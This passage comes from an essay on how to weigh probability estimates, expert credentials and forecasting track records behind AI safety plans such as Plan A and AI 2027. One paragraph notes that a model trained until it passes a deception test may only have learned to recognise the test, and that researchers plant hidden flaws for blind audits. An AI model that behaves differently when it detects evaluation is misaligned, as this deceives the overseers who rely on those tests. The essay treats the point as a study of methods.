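A second mistake is to count the same risk twice. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated that if governments tried Plan A from early 2029, the chance of a great future would be 42 per cent. A critic could multiply that by a 10 per cent chance of adoption, a 50 per cent chance that the deal survives and a 90 per cent chance that no hidden project succeeds, and conclude that Plan A has less than a 2 per cent chance of leading to a great future. But the 42 per cent is for the plan as a whole, so it should already allow for collapse and hidden projects. Multiplying it by the chance of adoption alone gives about 4 per cent. That figure is low mostly because of the low odds of adoption, which don't measure how well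 the plan would work if governments tried it.

Dividing any plan into enough parts can also make it look hopeless. For example, someone might give the claim "investigators can trace the chips" a 90 per cent probability, then split it into six parts: the records survive, customers cooperate, satellites spot the large buildings, inspectors get in, smugglers come forward, and nobody bribes the auditors. Giving each part a cautious 90 per cent lowers the combined estimate to 53 per cent, although nothing about the chips has changed. To match the original estimate, each part would need about 98 per cent, and few people are comfortable being that confident about all six. Some of the parts are also substitutes. Satellites are partly there to catch what the records miss, so the plan can survive the failure of either one.

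The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump, who went on to win the Republican nomination, had about a 2 per cent chance of doing so. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages and gave Trump even odds at each.

### The 2043 paper

The most ambitious use of this method on AI is a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They named ten things that would all have to happen for it to exist by 2043.

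| Step | Odds given in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Industry massively expands chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
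| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

The product is 0.4 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about the independence problem and meant to estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. That is the right method, but it is hard to follow because it requires picturing a world where those steps have happened. If AI learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour, companies could use millions of AI workers to design robots and build power stations. The estimates of 60 per cent for robots and 46 per cent for chips and power seem low for that world.

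Three years later, the 60 per cent for algorithms seems too low, because AI agents took over much of programming in early 2026 and Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The fast-learning step is less settled. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely remaining barrier is the large amount of data that models need, though he considers it a smaller barrier in AI research, where companies can generate data in bulk. In Plan A's story, AI that learns on the job from little data is still only a promising result in 2031.

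The 16 per cent for cost lowered the total more than any other step, and it depends on how much computing a human-level worker needs. One commenter on Plan A estimated that the human brain performs a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly as many as one H100 chip. At $10,000 a chip, the price implied by the scenario, five years of continuous use costs about 23 cents an hour before electricity. One artificial worker could therefore use about a hundred chips before the hardware cost reached $25 an hour. The step is still hard if a worker needs many thousands of chips, but efficiency is also improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing per watt rose by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, it would be about 145 times higher in 2043 than in 2026.

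Supply has also grown quickly. The same study estimated that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power. On the current trend, the leading one in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. The researchers thought industry could probably supply the chips and the money. Robot production is harder to judge. In Plan A it takes off in 2032, but the AI Futures Project lists how fast robots could build more robots among the questions it wants someone to study properly.

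The two documents overlap at the regulation step. Political pressure to slow AI is much stronger than in 2023, so the 70 per cent given for this step might now seem generous. Yet Plan A, the most elaborate slowdown anyone has written, still reaches top-expert AI in 2035 and begins the climb to superintelligence in 2040, both before the paper's 2043 deadline. Regulation can therefore delay AI by a decade without preventing it by the deadline. The odds for war, pandemic and depression also depend on timing, because they covered twenty years. If the technology arrives around 2030, there is much less time for such events to interfere.

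Small revisions to several steps in a long product can change the result a lot. Raising the first five probabilities to 95, 80, 80, 90 and 90 per cent, and leaving the other five alone, moves the result from 0.4 to about 19 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and someone could defend lower ones, especially for learning and robots, but "below 1 per cent" is no longer a sound current estimate. Before multiplying any such list of probabilities, it helps to estimate the whole outcome separately. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten or more, probably either one of the steps is wrong or the steps are linked, and it is worth finding out which before believing either number.

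## Asking whether the authors' expertise fits the claim

Every probability multiplied in an estimate like the 2043 paper's is somebody's judgement, and so are many of the figures in Plan A. Before relying on one, a reader can ask whether the person who gave it has had a chance to learn to make that kind of estimate. Long experience doesn't show that they have, because some jobs make people more confident without improving their judgement much.

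### When experience teaches

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to work out in which jobs expert judgment can be trusted. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single course of action, run through it in their heads and act, and who do this very well. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

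They eventually agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. A stock trader gets plenty of practice but fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands, but good bets win often enough for players to learn which bets are good.

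Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for spotting patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was infecting them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas people who write safety plans usually give reasons for their claims. If a claim rests on a calculation, others can check the calculation, so the author's experience matters less. But the inputs are often hunches. For example, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much a compute shortage would slow AI research rests on a guess about the current pace of software progress. The two conditions apply to guesses like that one. The author's confidence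 is little help, since Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

### Where experts do well and badly

By the early 1990s, researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. James Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that these researchers had been studying different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had looked at fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable.

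Shanteau found evidence of expertise in many fields, including among astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors, livestock judges and photo interpreters. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Most people in the second group have to predict what others will do, and they often find out late or never whether they were right.

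Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, are good with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. It also causes overconfidence, because it's hard for either the professionals or the people watching them to see where the skill stops. An AI safety plan can easily combine a task from each list in one sentence, such as by saying that inspectors will count the declared chips and notice if any are missing.

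### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, ran the best-known test of expert judgement in politics and published it in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs for a living, and by 2003 he had collected more than 80,000 probability estimates. A typical question asked whether something would increase, decrease or stay about the same. The average expert did about as well as someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than about other regions. Accuracy was highest for questions about the coming year and fell towards chance three to five years out.

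Kahneman and Klein blame the task, rather than the forecasters, for failures in long-term political forecasting. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, and whether anyone could have known. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible. This goes a little further than Tetlock's results, which show that nobody in a large group of experts was reliably good at it, but the difference hardly matters for a plan that needs a treaty to hold for ten years.

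### Whether reputation picks out the accurate experts

Even in a field where people can learn, a reader has to decide which members to believe, and the obvious method is to go by reputation. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler count superior, reproducible performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers identify experts by asking their peers. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested how well peer judgment works.

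They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people from medicine, epidemiology, ecology, and animal and plant health. Each group had 13 to 25 members, from relative novices to people with decades of experience, and five of the six groups included someone with more than a hundred publications. After brief introductions, participants privately rated from 0 to 10 how well they and the others would do on a test. It had five to ten factual questions, whose answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. Participants gave a best guess and a range for each question, discussed everyone's answers, and answered again.

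Workshop participants agreed closely about who would do well, even though in some workshops most of them had only just met. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their peers' ratings of them ran from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The ratings also rose with years of experience, but they were not a reliable guide to accuracy. The correlation between how well regarded people were and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 in the first round and from −0.47 to 0.12 in the second, where a negative figure means that better-regarded people made smaller errors. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

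The groups were small, however. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and one workshop narrowly missed that. The average across the six workshops, weighted by size, is a positive correlation of about 0.18 between experts' standing and their accuracy. That would explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy, so standing probably predicts accuracy, but only weakly.

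The organisers had invited only people with relevant training or experience, so this doesn't show that qualifications are worthless. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople on questions in their own area. A doctorate in the right subject is a reason to listen to someone, but a longer publication list is a poor reason to prefer one qualified person to another. Discussion helped much more, improving the average answer in all six workshops. Afterwards, the average was usually at least as accurate as the best-regarded member's answers.

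### The fields a plan draws on

Chip manufacturing is the closest of these fields to Shanteau's first list. Engineers measure wafers throughout production and learn within months what share of the chips work, and they repeat this thousands of times. A process engineer's estimate of how many chips a factory can produce therefore deserves a lot of trust. The same engineer has had much less practice predicting how long it will take to develop a tamper-resistant monitoring device that nobody has built before.

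In computer security, attackers get much better feedback than defenders. Someone who breaks into a system knows at once that the attack has worked. A defender who sees no intruder may have kept everyone out or may have missed a careful one. So professional testers are very believable when they say that a company's defences are weak. Most plans, however, need assurance that a foreign intelligence service could not steal the model weights, and the testers' credentials count for much less when they say that.

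Arms-control inspection, roughly like auditing, includes some tasks that experts tend to do well and others that they tend to do badly. Inspectors get regular practice at counting declared items, checking seals and comparing records, and photo interpreters are on Shanteau's list of good performers. Finding hidden programmes is a job for intelligence analysts, who are on his list of poor performers. They seldom learn what they have missed, and the few answers they get can come years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium while the International Atomic Energy Agency was visiting its declared sites. The opposite mistake emerged twelve years later, when searchers found no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons that American agencies had judged Iraq to hold. A former inspector is a good authority on how to verify the chips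 that Plan A's governments declare, but a much weaker one on what share would stay hidden.

Machine-learning engineers can see from numerical results within hours or days that an experiment is failing, and they may run hundreds of small experiments in a year. Their experience is therefore a very good guide to what current methods can do and how much computing they take. It is a weaker guide to the largest training runs, which are few and differ from one another. It also goes out of date quickly, because someone who last trained models in 2022 learned on systems that behave differently from today's. Engineers can't infer much from high test scores about how a model will behave once people rely on it.

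Nobody has had feedback on aligning systems smarter than people. Researchers do get feedback on current models, but it may mislead them, which would make this what Hogarth calls a wicked learning environment. Suppose a developer keeps training a model until it passes a test for deception. The model may have become honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Either way, it passes and the developer becomes more confident. Credentials in alignment therefore lend more weight to a criticism than to a reassurance, because people who have watched many safeguards fail can often say how the next one might.

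Alignment researchers can create some of the missing feedback themselves. For example, they can train a model with a hidden flaw and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. That gives a clear right or wrong answer, though only for a model no smarter than the people examining it. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* describes another test for fields where outcomes are hard to confirm: whether an expert treats similar cases alike and different cases differently. An assessor who gives the same safeguard very different odds on two occasions fails this test. Passing it proves less, because someone can be consistent and still wrong, as an astrologer might be.

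The question that matters most to Plan A is whether its deal would last, and treaty politics is the field with the least feedback on that question. Diplomats find out quickly whether the other side will accept particular wording, but they see very few agreements through from signature to collapse, and the causes of collapse are usually disputed. Plan A says its authors know far more about AI than about its politics, so a China specialist would be a natural addition to the team. The specialist could correct mistakes about how Beijing makes decisions, but Tetlock's results give little reason to expect a much better forecast of whether the deal would last.

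Simple statistics may predict how long a treaty will last better than experts do. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgement with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The rules did better largely because they were consistent. For a treaty, the simplest rule is to count how often comparable agreements have broken down. The AI Futures Project wants someone to study those rates more seriously and to consider how Plan A differs from past agreements. Those differences matter because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, a rule needs a body of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Arms-control history offers only a few such cases, so anyone's honest estimate of how long the deal would last will have a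 wide range.

### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Nathan Ballantyne (2018) calls people trespassers when they are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds. When medical researchers tested the idea and found that it didn't work, Pauling accused them of fraud.

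Ballantyne thinks trespassing is most common on what he calls hybridised questions, which require evidence or skills from more than one field. He considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the other field has nothing relevant to contribute, but an outsider is badly placed to know that. The second is that the trespasser's own evidence settles the question, but then it is odd that informed people still disagree. The third, which he expects to be among the most common, is that the trespasser's skills carry over to the other field.

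Skills sometimes carry over to new problems. In one experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed its depth. But skills carry over less well as the new task becomes less like the old one, and people often don't notice when their skills have failed to carry over. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three quarters gave a number, applying a method that had worked on their other problems. Friedman's complaint that Plan A mistakes technical legibility for political feasibility is a more sophisticated charge of the same kind.

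In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith objects that Ballantyne never says who decides where the boundaries are. In practice experts certify one another, and a group can do that for years without knowing what it claims to know. Smith's examples include a school of macroeconomists who cited one another's papers, won Nobel prizes and then gave bad advice in the financial crisis. He also cites the writer Zeynep Tufekci, who was right about masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic when the health authorities were wrong. Smith concedes that the pandemic also produced plenty of cranks. The successful outsiders he cites, like Wentworth's dairy farmer, were picked out afterwards, so they show that outsiders can be right but not how often.

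The objection has more force for AI than for medicine, because there is no established profession of verifying AI treaties or controlling superintelligence. Everyone who writes about these things comes from another field. Ballantyne largely agrees: "I suspect we must trespass to answer most important questions." He suggests that people should never do it alone and should have someone from the other field test their answers. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, add that a justified trespasser needs a good sense of how and to whom to defer. By this standard, a machine-learning researcher may write a chapter on inspections as long as someone who has done inspections works on it too. Inviting specialists to comment after publication is better than nothing, but by then the plan's structure is hard to change.

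### Questions to put to a biography

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that judges and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from the person's credentials and track record. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* warns that applying such tests in any depth takes expertise of its own, so novices who lean on them too heavily are overreaching in much the same way. A biography is therefore better for finding a mismatch between a person and a claim than for proving that the claim is sound. These questions need no technical knowledge:

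- **What did this person actually do, and which claims does that work cover?** An "AI expert" may have trained models, attacked them or written about regulating them.
- **How did they find out when they were wrong, and how soon?** If the biography doesn't make this clear, it is a good question to put to the author.
- **How often have they done it?** Two hundred site inspections teach more than one treaty negotiation, however famous the treaty.
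- **When did they last do it?** This matters most in machine learning and least in diplomacy.
- **What was the title or prize for?** Employers and prize committees often reward seniority, publications or one brilliant result, none of which is the same as being right about questions like this one.
- **Who covered the other fields?** Look for a named contributor with practical experience behind each critical claim, and for signs that this person could change the text, such as a published disagreement.
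- **Where do they say their knowledge stops?** Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers usually decline questions outside their area. An author who is equally sure about chip yields and Chinese politics has probably had good feedback on one of them at most.

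## Weighing the authors' track record

Past forecasts are better evidence of an author's forecasting skill than a biography, which can show only whether the author had the chance to learn. Alexander, introducing Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, attributes its predictions to "the best AI forecasters alive". The authors' record is good but more limited than that phrase suggests, and most of it concerns the speed of AI progress, whereas much of Plan A concerns what governments would do.

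### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

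Suppose three people each forecast ten events, eight of which happen:

| Probability given to every event | Score for each event that happens | Score for each event that doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Suppose several people each give probabilities for ten events, and eight of the events happen. On the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who was certain that all ten would happen scores 0.20, no better than someone who gave each event 60 per cent. Someone who gave each event 80 per cent scores 0.16. That person is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probability matches how often the events happened, but can't tell which eight will happen. Someone who gave those eight 95 per cent and the other two 20 per cent would score 0.01.

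A reader can score a track record only if its forecasts have dates and are specific enough to turn out false. The record also has to be complete, because anyone can look accurate by leaving out the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual industry survey, is one model of a complete record because it grades its own predictions in public. It lists 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits (48 per cent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The value of that hit rate depends on how hard the predictions were, so a record also needs a baseline, such as what other informed people expected at the time.

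### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo's reputation began with an August 2021 blog post, published more than a year before ChatGPT, that forecast AI's development year by year up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the result as "He got it all right", though it also lists several things he got wrong.

*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) is a more careful check. Its author picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and spent about an hour grading them, mostly by intuition. The yearly grades add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were right, but only seven of the sixteen for 2024. Some decline is natural because each year in the story builds on the one before.

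Kokotajlo correctly predicted some things that few people expected in 2021. He wrote that AI companies would earn enough to recover their training costs within about a year. He also wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering, in what he called bureaucracies. This fairly describes today's reasoning models and teams of agents. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

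He and Collier also discussed the predictions he got wrong. He had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage by 2024, but the shortage got worse. He had expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into ideological camps, each with its own technology, and that didn't happen. He had thought companies would train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research. Some of his errors were underestimates. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and now puts the number in the billions.

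The outside grader had the impression that the technical predictions held up better than the social ones. This matters for Plan A, whose most doubtful claims are political. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and there is no comparable 2021 story to use as a baseline. When Collier asked how much the essay should make her trust his later work, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

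### *AI 2027* and its moving dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote in *AI 2027* (2025) that their goal was predictive accuracy, but they didn't expect every detail to come true. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance to the particular goals their fictional AI develops. The story needed a specific goal, and any single one would have been unlikely.

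The authors therefore grade the scenario by pace, where 100 per cent means events are on schedule and 50 per cent means they are moving half as fast. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace at about 65 per cent, and a note they added in July raised it to 75. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

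| What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind by mid-2026 | About four months, perhaps more |
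| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

This is a respectable set of results, and the authors reported the failures themselves. They name public attention to AI as their biggest numerical error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. But they graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging by category gave 58 to 66 per cent, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75. In August they dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 predictions about compute. Some of the rise since February could come from this change of questions, though the old ones may be little use for measuring the current pace.

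The forecast dates need similar care. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the authors' modal, or single most likely, year for AGI. Their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says newspapers exaggerated how far the group had pushed back its forecasts by comparing the old mode with new medians. Still, both medians had moved later by January 2026, Kokotajlo's to December 2030 and Lifland's to 2035.

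Over a longer period, both men's forecasts had moved much further in the other direction, toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model-based forecast had given a less than 4 per cent chance of an AI-driven speedup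 that large by November. METR would not be surprised by a figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the forecast may have missed by less than it now seems. If the estimate holds, the team's range was much too narrow and underestimated the speed of progress.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but this makes their track records harder to judge. The same people have given medians of 2027, 2030 and 2027 again, so an admirer or a critic can later quote whichever suits. A fair assessment would grade every forecast each author made, including the less accurate ones.

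### Second out of 413

Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. He came second among 413 entries in a forecasting survey about AI in 2025. This result is better evidence than either scenario in one respect, because everyone answered the same questions and the organisers compared the answers with what happened.

The forecasting group Sage ran the survey. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author also entered, it had eleven questions: five about benchmarks, four about the danger levels OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public attention. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the entrants overestimated the year-end score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 per cent when the true figure was 81, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Someone who expected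 everything to go fast would therefore have done badly on at least one of these questions, which counts in Greenblatt's favour.

Eleven questions are still very few. Entering later could also help, since some people entered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and some after. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 scored 24 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, which already beat earlier entrants' median forecast for the end of 2025.

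Greenblatt has revised his forecasts too. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. He also made an easily checked forecast in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, where he expected Anthropic's prediction to be proved clearly wrong by the middle of 2027.

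### How far a good record should move a reader

Suppose strong forecasters get 80 per cent of their calls right and ordinary ones get 60 per cent. Before looking at an author's record, a reader gives a 10 per cent chance that the author is strong. The reader then finds that the author got eight calls right out of ten. A strong forecaster would get exactly eight right about 30 per cent of the time and an ordinary one about 12 per cent, so this record is about 2.5 times as likely if the author is strong. Multiplying the reader's starting odds of 1 to 9 by 2.5 gives 2.5 to 9, or a probability of about 22 per cent.

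Eight correct predictions out of ten should therefore roughly double the reader's confidence that the author is a strong forecaster, though the author is still more likely to be an ordinary one. Forty out of fifty would raise the probability to about 92 per cent, but only if the predictions were independent, and many of Kokotajlo's weren't. Chatbots, hype, revenue and expensive training runs all became more likely once language models improved quickly, so anyone who foresaw the improvement had a good chance of getting several of them right.

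Missing entries distort the estimate even more. If the author in the example had made fourteen calls, and admirers forgot four of the misses, the real record would be eight out of fourteen. That record favours "ordinary" by more than 6 to 1, which lowers the 10 per cent to below 2 per cent.

A contest with many entrants raises a related problem, because someone will probably score well by luck. Imagine a simpler contest in which 413 ordinary forecasters each answer ten yes-or-no questions. Each has only a 1 in 165 chance of getting all ten right, yet two or three of them probably will. If a tenth of the entrants were instead strong forecasters, we would expect perfect scores from four or five of them and about two ordinary ones. Someone with a perfect score would then have a two in three chance of being a strong forecaster, which is useful to know but far from the near-certainty that "1 in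 165" seems to imply.

Differences in forecasting skill are often hard to detect, even with more careful measurement. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. The answers varied so much between questions that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by chance about 94 per cent of the time.

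Selection also affects "What 2026 Looks Like". Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and hardly anyone rereads the ones who were wrong. This problem affects *AI 2027* less because Kokotajlo was already known for his forecasts when he and his co-authors published it, and thousands of people were waiting to see if he could do it again. The mixed but respectable results of *AI 2027* are therefore better evidence of skill than the more impressive results of the essay that made him famous.

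### A tournament about extinction

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt worry a great deal about AI, so it would help to know if people with good track records generally share that worry. The largest attempt to find out was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had stood out for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they forecast and debated 172 questions, earning rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

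According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either group, though both had incentives to share their best arguments.

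By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, so the organisers could compare the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that they wanted to see whether the people who were right about the near future had a particular view of the distant future. The institute's follow-up report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Near-term accuracy therefore gave no general reason to prefer the more worried group or the less worried one.

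The groups did differ on AI. For developments that actually happened, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Both are poor. Giving 24.6 per cent to something that happens results in a Brier score of 0.57, much worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would get. The comparison also leaves out developments that didn't happen, so it favours anyone who gave high odds to everything. Still, it suggests that superforecasters underestimated AI despite their general skill. That is a reason to give less weight to the part of their 0.38 per cent forecast of extinction that rests on slow progress. Extinction also depends on whether advanced AI would be hostile and whether people could stop it, and none of the 38 questions tested that.

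### Who underestimated AI

More recent forecasts show the same bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He reports that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that both expected slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated the pace, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

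The errors were large. Todd was more bullish than most and forecast 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

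Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its predictions were somewhat too fast overall, but almost everyone else's were much too slow. This comparison with other forecasters is the best evidence in the authors' favour, and their own grading lacks it. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the biggest company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

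However, forecasting well in one period of rapid change doesn't show whether someone has good judgement or just tends to expect rapid change. Most of Todd's questions ask how quickly some number will rise, so optimists had an advantage on nearly all of them in these 18 months. Todd and most other forecasters did correctly expect AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Plan A forecasts explosive growth in the 2030s, and nothing in its authors' record tests that forecast yet.

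### From predicting to planning

A plan requires conditional forecasts rather than ordinary ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether the Democrats will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how a Democratic win would change the odds of a stock market crash. AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans at ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional questions among the things researchers still have to test them on. Human forecasters have also been scored almost entirely on ordinary questions.

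Almost every important claim in Plan A is about what will happen if governments adopt the deal: investigators will find the chips, China will keep to the terms, and research will slow by the amount the authors expect. Nobody can score those claims unless governments adopt it, and even then nobody will see what would have happened without it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue more generally in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

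The authors' forecasting record is a good reason to take seriously their view of how little time governments have. Whether Plan A would work depends on how inspectors, regulators and two rival governments behave, and the authors' record is weakest on questions like these. They expected Beijing to consolidate its AI industry in mid-2026, and it apparently didn't. Plan A depends on their being right about how the same government would respond to a much more unusual proposal.

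The authors could start to build a more relevant record by publishing conditional forecasts that will resolve within a year or two. Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate its own companies first, so he could estimate how likely inspectors are to complete a first audit within twelve months if Congress passes such a law, and how likely China is to propose talks within six. Readers would learn more about Plan A from ten or twenty such forecasts, with probabilities, than from another accurate prediction of benchmark scores.

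## Weighing interests, ties and kept promises

A skilled forecaster can still give a misleading account of a plan for money, out of loyalty or from fear of losing a job. To judge that risk, a reader can ask whether the author gains if people believe the plan, was free to criticise it, and has kept the promises made in earlier plans. An author often looks credible on one of these questions and not on another. For example, a researcher who owns no shares may be afraid to contradict an employer, and a founder with billions at stake may have kept every promise.

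### What sponsorship does to drug research

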